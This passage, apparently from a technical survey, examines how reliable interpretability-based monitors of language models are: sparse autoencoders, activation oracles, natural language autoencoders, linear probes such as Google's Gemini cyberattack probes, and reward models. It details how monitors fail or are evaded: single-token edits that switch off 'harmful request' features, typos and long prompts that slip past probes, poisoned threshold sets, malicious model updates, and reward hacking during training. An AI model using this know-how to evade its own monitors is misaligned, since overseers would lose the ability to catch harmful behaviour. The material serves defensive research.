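People supplied the labels in the bird collection. That is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model for concepts. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one to double a list of 18 attributes.

Even careful labels leave room for error, because they usually record that a photograph shows a hooked beak but not where the beak is. If every hooked beak in the training photographs belongs to a bird with a dark back, *f* can score "hooked beak" from the colour of the back and still match every label. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a mild version of this problem in portraits. An encoder trained only on labels for whether each concept was present reconstructed the background about as well as the face, even though all its concepts were parts of the face.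 The paper's own design also trains on outlines of where each concept appears, and it reconstructed the face better than the background. But one model produces those outlines and another determines which concepts are present, so both models join the trusted base.

Good final decisions don't show that the concepts are right either. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied a related type of classifier, which explains its answer by pointing to stored image patches that resemble parts of the new picture. They replaced the stored bird patches with patches from pictures of cars and made small adjustments to the model. The best of three networks still named the right bird species 85.7% of the time, down from 87.2%, although its explanations now compared birds to cars. Concept bottleneck models resist this manipulation, in the researchers' view, because their training ties each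 concept to a label, though this protection depends on the quality of the labels.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations of a finished model, without a list of concepts. Individual neurons are hard to name, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. The autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

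*z* = φ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function φ removes small values, for example by keeping only the *k* largest. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the constants *b* until the rebuilt *ĥ* is close to *h*. Each position in *z* is a feature. A large autoencoder for Google's Gemma2-9B has about 131,000 features.

Features are labelled only after training, when a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. Training never used that description, so nothing in it made the feature match. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists "was", "has" and "is" among the words that activate one feature of Gemma2-9B. The label "auxiliary verbs" would fit that list, but it would not account for the feature's strong responses to "blood" and part of "phospholipids" in the sentence that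 activates it most, which is about fats in the blood.

### Models that describe activations in words

A newer approach trains a language model to read activations and write about them, which removes the separate step of labelling features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations taken from the same model. The prompt contains placeholders, and the researchers add the activations at those positions inside the oracle. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

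- questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should use
- seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions
- passages in which the oracle must predict the words before or after the activations

These answers all describe the text that produced the activations, because nobody knows what the activations themselves contain. An oracle can therefore do well by reconstructing the text and answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate.

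To get around this, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that were not in the text. Some of their test models had learned to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When models had been fine-tuned on the favourite foods and sports of invented people, the oracle answered about 14% of questions about those people correctly on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These are good results for researchers looking for leads, but they are much less useful to a verifier, because the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and gives wrong answers in the same manner as right ones.

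Natural language autoencoders do without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic. The verbaliser AV turns an activation *h* into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor AR turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

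‖*h* − AR(AV(*h*))‖²

The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody labels explanations during this phase, but in a preparatory phase both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers instructed it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

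Explanations of this kind have already helped find faulty training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), developers now commonly use the method in audits before releasing a model.

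The explanations also contain many false statements, even without an adversary. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions in the text. They also found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead found that unsupported details increase under the standard training method, and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase.

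The reconstructor provides only a weak check on whether a description is true. On average, deleting a true statement hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge single statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the same weakness by scoring true accounts of an activation against alternatives. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false statements only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description scores well on reconstruction if it distinguishes one activation from the rest, which it can do even with a wrong detail in it.

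Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false statements by adding a language-model judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can only check statements about the text, so it cannot check whether the model was really considering a Russian-speaking user, which is not written anywhere. For that reason, the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls explanations implausible rather than false, even when one describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs.

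Compute also limits how much of a transcript the explanations can cover. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so in one set of tests Anthropic's researchers sampled 50 random positions per transcript. In one of those tests, the sample often missed suspicions that the model had written out elsewhere in its answer. The researchers recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses and then confirming them by other means. This is sensible advice, and it rules out a verdict based on the explanation alone.

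### How easily the features of a sparse autoencoder change

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a sparse autoencoder's features change when an attacker alters a single token of the input. The attacker knows the weights of the language model and the autoencoder. The tests covered Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B on short texts from four datasets, including harmful requests and news headlines.

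For whole sets of features the measure is the overlap ratio. If *I*(*z*) is the set of the *k* most active features, the overlap between two texts is

|*I*(*z*₁) ∩ *I*(*z*₂)| / *k*

For single features, the measure is how often the attack switches a chosen feature on or off. The attacker may aim for any change at all (untargeted) or for the features of a particular unrelated text (targeted), which gives four scenarios:

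| Scenario | Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, whole set | Make the features differ from the original ones | Overlap with the original falls to 20–30% |
| Targeted, whole set | Imitate the features of an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubles, from below 30% |
| Targeted, single feature | Give one feature the state it has in the unrelated text | The attack changes more than 60% of the chosen features |
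| Untargeted, single feature | Switch on a very inactive feature or switch off a very active one | Switching on consistently fails, probably because many of these features never activate for any text |

Switching features off was easier than switching them on, and succeeded about 90% of the time. This is the more worrying direction for a verifier that raises an alarm when a "harmful request" feature is active, because switching that feature off would make the verifier accept a harmful request. Li and colleagues conclude that current sparse autoencoders are not robust enough to monitor language models reliably. They suggest that filtering out the unstable features might help, but leave that to future work.

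Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the top features stayed the same, and none of the individually chosen features switched on or off. A rule that depends on one well-chosen feature may therefore tolerate ordinary rewording but still fail against someone trying to defeat it.

It is less clear whether the problem is in the autoencoder. An autoencoder is a fixed function, so if the features changed, the activations must have changed at least slightly. To test whether that change mattered, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a request is harmful or a headline is about business. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and the increase was below one point in half of the 12 combinations of model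 and dataset. A simple classifier could still detect the broad concept in the activations, so for that concept the problem is in the autoencoder.

The probes don't measure finer concepts, though, and some of the altered texts do mean something different. In one example, the headline "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and its overlap with a headline about a runner rose from 27% to 61%. A good encoder should distinguish sales from defenses. The study assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only a little, which is often true of long texts but not of a five-word headline.

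The overlap ratio also exaggerates some changes. If a feature switches on above 1.00, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 removes it from the set, just as a fall from 9 to 0 would. This can't explain everything, since in another published example only two of the five strongest features kept their places. Comparing how far the activations moved with how far they move between ordinary paraphrases would help separate a fragile encoder from a change in the activations themselves. A better encoder can fix the first problem, but the second affects every monitor that reads that layer.

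### When a bottleneck helps and when it hurts

Earlier studies of concept bottleneck models reached different conclusions about their robustness. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that a bottleneck made the final decisions more robust by filtering out irrelevant variation. Sinha and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the concept scores were unstable and gave attackers a new target. Both findings can be right, because Rasheed's group measured the decisions and Sinha's group measured the concepts.

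Zhang and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a bottleneck version built on the same network. They made their test pictures with an image generator, so they could disturb a picture either by adding noise to the list of numbers the generator turns into a picture or by flipping named attributes, such as a wing colour, before generating it.

When the bird images were randomly disturbed, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the other model at every strength, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant only when five of the 15 attributes were flipped. On an easier dataset of ten everyday categories, neither model changed its answer much. The models differed more clearly under deliberate attacks. The bottleneck was more robust when the attacker manipulated the generator's numbers but less robust when the attacker manipulated concepts.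 The number of concepts also affected stability, but not in a consistent direction. Under large concept flips, the bottleneck was slightly more stable with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36.

Flipping five attributes of a bird may turn it into a different species, in which case a changed answer is correct. The concept tests therefore partly measure how much each model relies on the attributes. All the pictures were synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results may differ for real photographs.

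Sridhar reports a much more dramatic improvement from a defence called stability regularisation. It adds a penalty during training if a small change in the concept scores would be enough to change the predicted species. The abstract states that the smallest successful change grew from 0.46 to over 4,200, and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original. The results table shows that these two figures belong to different models:

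| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy | Smallest change that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

The model that kept its accuracy reached 14.3, and the one that passed 4,200 lost more than ten points.

The larger figure can't be an ordinary distance between concept scores. There are 312 scores, each between 0 and 1, so no two birds can be more than √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If the model correctly names an albatross and an auklet, replacing the albatross's scores with the auklet's changes the answer and moves the scores by at most 17.7. The table calls its measure a relative norm, but whatever the scaling is, the numbers don't show how much harder an attack became.

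The penalty also does not help the many verifiers that use the concept scores themselves. It is calculated from the annotated concepts and the weights that lead from concepts to species, so it can make *g* less sensitive but does not change the encoder *f*. Sridhar correctly argues that larger changes in the concepts require larger changes in the pixels, but the size of the pixel change depends on how sensitive *f* is to pixels, and a sensitive encoder needs only a tiny one.

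### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Experiments like these can only reveal attacks that somebody tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against all changes up to a certain size, and it works for large networks because it uses only their outputs. The procedure runs the classifier many times on noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise rarely changes the answer, the input must be some distance from any input for which the most frequent answer would be different.

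Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most frequent answer has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has *p*_B. The answer then stays the same for every change to the input of size less than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.10, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius *R* is about 0.13. For concepts that are either present or absent, a variant flips each one at random with a fixed probability. It guarantees that the answer survives any combination of up to Δ flips.

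Several conditions come with such a certificate:

- It applies to the majority vote. The original network, run once without noise, has no guarantee.
- It applies to one input, and the next input needs its own calculation.
- It covers changes in the space where the noise was added. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the generator's numbers, so their certificates cover other pictures that the generator would draw from nearby numbers. A sticker on a real stop sign is outside them.
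- It holds with a stated confidence, 95% in their experiments, because the probabilities are estimates from 1,000 noisy runs.

The number of runs also limits the radius. With ten categories and 1,000 runs, the statistical bounds allow a radius of at most about 2.5σ, even if every run gives the same answer. On the easy dataset, Zhang and colleagues' two models had almost identical radii, as one would expect if both were near this limit. More noise raises the limit but can also lower accuracy by degrading the classifier's inputs. On the bird images, the standard classifier generally had larger radii than the bottleneck model under Gaussian noise.

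For a sparse autoencoder, one could add the noise to the activations and certify that a feature stays on within a distance *R*. But the attacker in Li and colleagues' study changes a word, and the certificate doesn't limit how far that change moves the activations. Limiting it would require a separate bound through all the layers below the autoencoder.

### Certified stable and consistently wrong

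A certificate guarantees that the encoder's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a car company trains an encoder for the concept "pedestrian on the road" using photographs in which every pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, and the encoder learns to detect stripes. For simplicity, let two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an image: *s* for how clearly it shows stripes and *p* for how clearly it shows a person. The encoder reports a pedestrian if *s* is greater than 0.5 and ignores *p*.

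Now a person crosses an unmarked road, with *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9. The encoder reports no pedestrian. The company applies smoothing with σ = 0.2. The answer changes only if the noise raises *s* by more than 0.4, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. So *p*_A is 0.977, *p*_B is 0.023, and

*R* = (0.2/2) × (2 − (−2)) = 0.4

The certificate correctly guarantees that no change to the image smaller than 0.4 will make the encoder detect the pedestrian, so a slightly sharper camera or a second photograph taken a moment later won't correct the mistake. An encoder that never detected pedestrians would score even higher on this measure, because its certified radius would be unlimited.

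As with trucks and their wheels, a test can reveal the problem only if it includes photographs that show one thing without the other, here people on unmarked roads and empty zebra crossings. To collect them, somebody first has to suspect that the encoder is responding to the stripes.

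## Probes that read the activations of the model they check

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and somebody has to name them afterwards. A probe looks for a single property that its developers chose in advance, such as harmful intent. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds a constant *b* to the weighted sum of the activations:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *w* is the list of weights.

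To train a probe, developers collect labelled texts, run them through the overseen model and save the activations. They turn each text's score, *s*, into a probability that the text is harmful, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjust *w* and *b*, but not the model, to minimize the average loss. The loss is −log *p* for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A score of 2 gives *p* = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the text is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless.

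Developers usually set the threshold after training the probe, often so that it flags 1% of a set of harmless texts. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that the probe flags at that threshold. Each harmful text that scores below the threshold is a false acceptance.

### The distance to the boundary

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and a threshold of zero. A prompt that produces *h* = (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and raises an alarm. The shortest way to a score of zero is straight against the direction of *w*, and its length is

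|*s*| / ‖*w*‖ = 2 / √(3² + 4²) = 2/5 = 0.4

The shift is (−0.24, −0.32). It takes the activations to (0.76, 0.68), where the score is 2.28 + 2.72 − 5 = 0.

A shift *d* changes the score by *w* · *d*, so the change depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. A shift at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged. For example, (41, −29) is very far from (1, 1), but both points score 2. The score alone also can't be used to tell how close a case is to the boundary, because doubling *w* and *b* doubles every score but leaves both points 0.4 from the boundary.

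The overseen model's representations belong to the trusted base along with the probe, because a change in them can change the probe's result. If developers update the model and the same prompt now produces (0.7, 0.7), the unchanged probe's score falls to −0.1 and the prompt passes. Protecting the file that holds *w* and *b* does not prevent this, and neither does signed evidence that the probe received genuine activations.

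### One score for many tokens

A model computes a separate list of activations for every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives a linear probe 1,000 possible scores. Some probes read only the last token. Others pool the scores:

- Averaging gives every token the same weight.
- A moving average updates a running score at each token, and the highest value it reaches counts.
- Attention pooling learns which tokens deserve more weight and takes a weighted average.
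- MultiMax computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each across the prompt and adds them up.
- Rolling means take attention-weighted averages over short windows, such as ten tokens, and keep the highest.

In long prompts, averaging a probe's token scores can hide a harmful request, while using the highest score causes more false alarms. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. With ten other tokens, the average is 3. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the request passes. The highest score is 5 in both cases, but a longer harmless prompt has more tokens that could cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, about 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens would be flagged, and almost every one with 900,000 tokens.

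### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind compared these designs in January 2026 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and the results informed the probes that Google runs in its Gemini products. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask very similar questions.

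The training data consisted of short prompts and synthetic conversations with several turns. Some conversations began innocently and later became malicious. The tests added long prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which the harmful request came before, after or between large bodies of code. They also included publicly known jailbreaks, which are additions or rewordings meant to get past a model's safety training, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. For comparison, the researchers instructed language models to classify the same prompts.

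| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
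| MultiMax, 20 scores per token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Rolling means (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe that averages over tokens missed almost every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic above, and one version of MultiMax raised false alarms on most ordinary long prompts. Rolling means avoided both problems without training on long prompts. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found a probe that performed about as well.

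Multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect even though the training data included such conversations. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But according to the study, none of its techniques greatly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

When choosing thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short ordinary prompts means about 70 false alarms for every attack. This weighting is sensible for a product with many users, but it allows a probe with a weighted error of 2.6% (last column) to miss 42% of the attacks in one category. Anyone who uses a probe to decide whether an agent may change a database should look at the missed attacks first.

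The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. The study also combined the two, using two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model classifies the rest. When the language model handled about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone. One combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually increased the error, because the probe was better than the language model on prompts with extreme probe scores. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking of these combinations is uncertain.

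This arrangement uses a compute-intensive classifier efficiently, but the probe alone decides the outcome for most prompts. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model, however capable that model is. Lowering this threshold is the obvious way to reduce false acceptances, but it requires more calls to the language model.

### Typing errors

Language models usually understand prompts with typing errors, but the errors can still change the models' activations. In one example, a user asks for the capital of "Crance", and the model answers that the capital of France is Paris. The activation at the end of the question is nevertheless rotated 44 degrees from its direction when "France" is spelled correctly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how such changes affect probes for malicious prompts.

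A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reads the model's activations at the last token of the user's message. It was trained and tested on about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 97.4% of malicious prompts. With about three small errors added near the end of each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop instead of a question mark, it detected 85.4%. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The mix of errors was a stress test and did not imitate a measured sample of users, but an attacker could easily make the same errors on purpose.

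In three model families, a typo turned the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe is most exposed when it reads a token close to the error. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help. Pooling did, but the best method depended on where the typos were:

| Probe | Detection lost with about three errors near the end | Detection lost with a typo in every second word |
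|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Small network, average of all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

David and colleagues also tested two remedies that keep the linear probe. Training on prompts with random typing errors raised detection of the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. The better remedy appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and reads the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. The software then removes the added text from the model's memory so that the text doesn't influence the answer. A probe trained and used this way detected 98.7% of the altered malicious prompts and 99.3% of the originals. The added text becomes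 another part of the trusted base, because the probe's weights fit only the activations that follow those exact words.

More worryingly, the linear probe also did poorly without typos when David and colleagues tested it on a dataset left out of its training data. Detection at a 1% false alarm rate averaged only 38.9% over the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The appended text raised this to 47.2%. A probe that detects 97% of attacks from familiar sources may therefore miss more than half of those from a new one, and the remedies for typing errors do little to prevent this.

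### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can affect the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how busy the server is.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models and compared their verdicts across three batch sizes and three number formats. Between two runs, 0.076% of the verdicts differed when the probes read the last token of the prompt, and 2.8% differed when they read the 20th token of the model's answer.

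The increase comes almost entirely from changes in the text. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks next, and the answer then continues differently. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of the answers. Verdicts at that position differed for 0.15% of answers whose recorded tokens matched and 12.9% of answers that had diverged. Most of these differences don't show up in accuracy, because about as many verdicts flip in one direction as in the other. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points.

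With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts, but the two larger models no longer fitted on the chip the study otherwise used. Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on the batch, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before probing it. An auditor who wants to reproduce a verdict should also keep the text the probe examined, because generating it again may produce different text. The tests covered film reviews and spam, which are easy to classify. Khatri expects verdicts on harder safety properties to flip more often, since more cases lie close to the probe's decision boundary.

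One configuration failed completely because Gemma 3 4B computed values too large for the 16-bit format float16, and 80% of the saved results were the error value "not a number" (NaN). Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false. An alarm that uses only this test would pass every case with a NaN score, so the software has to reject invalid scores explicitly.

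### Probes after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied 12 kinds of update to two small open models and measured how well unchanged probes still worked. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, moves activations only slightly, and it reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Lightweight fine-tuning, which can move activations much further, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal data degraded most often, and probes for whether a model would refuse a request degraded least.

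The information usually survived the update, but in a different direction. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. An easier repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test by Duan's criterion.

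AUC measures only how often harmful prompts score above harmless ones. If an update adds the same vector *d* to every activation, every score changes by *w* · *d*. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a different share of prompts exceeds the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 16 updates of public models, using thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts before each update.

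In 10 of the 18 test cases, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. The largest rise, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when the base version of Mistral 7B was replaced by the version trained to follow instructions, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. In one case, between two versions of the Mistral 7B instruction model, false alarms instead dropped to about a twentieth of their former rate, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users are unlikely to report a change of this kind, and the AUC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973.

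In the fine-tuning experiments, a short round of training on a safety dataset shifted the average harmless activation by 51 standard deviations. The shift was almost at right angles to *w* (a cosine of 0.04), but it was long enough to move the average about 51 × 0.04 ≈ 2 standard deviations along *w*. At the worst layer, false alarms reached 21 times their target. Training on general instructions shifted the average by 29 standard deviations, with a cosine of about −0.001, so the average barely moved along *w*.

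A company can fix a misplaced threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-alarm rate came back to within 2% of its target. The realignment that Duan recommends, when the map was fitted in one common way, preserved the AUC but left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A company that realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold as well.

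Resetting the threshold using stored prompts adds those prompts to the trusted base. With 1,000 stored prompts, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim considered an insider or supplier who can write to the stored set. When ten of the 1,000 prompts were harmful and had very high scores, the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The stored set needs the same protection as the probe's weights, and its contents need checking before each use.

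Shire and Kim also considered an attacker who produces the model update itself. For one of three categories of harm, this attacker reduced detection in three of five attempts without setting off either of two checks, one based on AUC and the other on the scores of harmless prompts. A third check, which measured detection on labelled harmful prompts that the company had kept separate from everything else, revealed the successful attempts. However, Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to it.

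### Carrying a probe to another model

Replacing the model is a bigger change than updating it, because two models can represent the same distinctions along completely different axes. If the new model rotated every activation in the two-number example by 90 degrees, the harmful prompt would produce (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the old probe would score it −4.

Such a turn leaves the angles between activations unchanged. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used this fact to make probes portable. They run a few hundred shared example texts, called anchors, through each model. For every new text they join the activations from all layers into one long list *g* and compute its angle to the corresponding list *g*ᵢ for each anchor:

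*r*ᵢ = arccos( *g* · *g*ᵢ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*ᵢ‖) )

The probe reads these angles instead of the activations. With 300 anchors, it receives 300 numbers whatever the size of the model. Moving it to a new model requires no labelled examples.

For safety monitoring, the researchers trained probes on answers that another model, Llama Guard 3, had labelled as safe or unsafe. On one dataset, the probes had an average AUC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on a different one. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. The transferred probes therefore kept, on average, about 85% of the improvement over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Ordinary linear probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer.

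Some transfers failed. A transferred probe that predicts whether a solution to a mathematical problem will be correct had an AUC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS 20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained information that the transferred probe did not detect. Safety probes also transferred poorly to GPT-OSS on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.575, but this estimate is uncertain because few of the model's answers were unsafe. Performance dropped more in tests that allowed only 10% false alarms.

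The method reduces the labels needed for development but not for validation. A transferred probe returns ordinary-looking scores even when they are meaningless, and detecting this requires labelled cases from the new model. The trusted base also grows to include the anchors, the model that supplied the training activations and, for the safety probes, Llama Guard's labels.

### Keeping probes useful during training

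Training or optimisation pressure can make activations stop revealing what a probe looks for. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that monitors failed in this way more often when their scores had more influence on the reward.

The simplest reply from defenders of probes is to keep the scores out of the training signal and use the probe only to monitor the finished model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should treat this as a firm rule for all tools that inspect a model's internals.

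*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) disputes the rule against using probes in training. Its experiments used probes as the training signal, but refitted them on labelled examples after every update of the model. Qwen3 14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes. Probes trained from scratch afterwards still separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. New probes for harmfulness had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original model. However, the retrained models rarely refused harmful requests openly, and often responded with garbled text or changed the subject.

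These results are good evidence that retraining can keep a property detectable, at least for small models and without an attacker who adapts. The new probes were fitted to the same kind of labelled examples as those used in training, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases.

Another approach computes the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that probes could monitor the model better with this method than after training through the probe. With extended training, though, the model began to answer with long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored low for harmfulness. Developers therefore have to test a model's behaviour separately from whether probes can still read its activations.

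A held-out probe helps with the second of these tests. Developers train it on separate data, refit it after updates and never use its scores as a reward. They also have to avoid using it to choose between training runs, because if engineers check it every week and keep whichever model scores better, it becomes part of the training signal.

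## Reward models and AI judges as verifiers

Probes can lose their value when developers optimise a model against them, but reward models are designed for that use. Developers train a reward model to imitate people's preferences, then use its scores to choose outputs or train another model. An AI judge's scores can be used in the same ways, with the standard written into its prompt. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes compute the reward instead, but most tasks have no such checker. Every learned score contains errors, so optimising for high scores also favours outputs whose scores are too high.

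### Learning from comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs of responses. For a prompt *x*, annotators read two responses and choose the better one, *y*_w, over the other, *y*_l. The network *R* gives each response a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between the numbers into a probability:

P(*y*_w preferred to *y*_l) = 1/(1 + e^−(*R*(*x*, *y*_w) − *R*(*x*, *y*_l)))

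This is the same logistic function that turns a probe's score into a probability, applied here to the difference between two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log P. The loss is 0.05 if the response that people chose leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

This formula depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so training doesn't determine whether a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 3 on another. A verifier that accepts every response above a fixed threshold assumes that scores are comparable across prompts. The comparisons also don't record whether either response was acceptable, since an annotator who sees two bad answers still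 has to pick one.

### Two ways of using the scores

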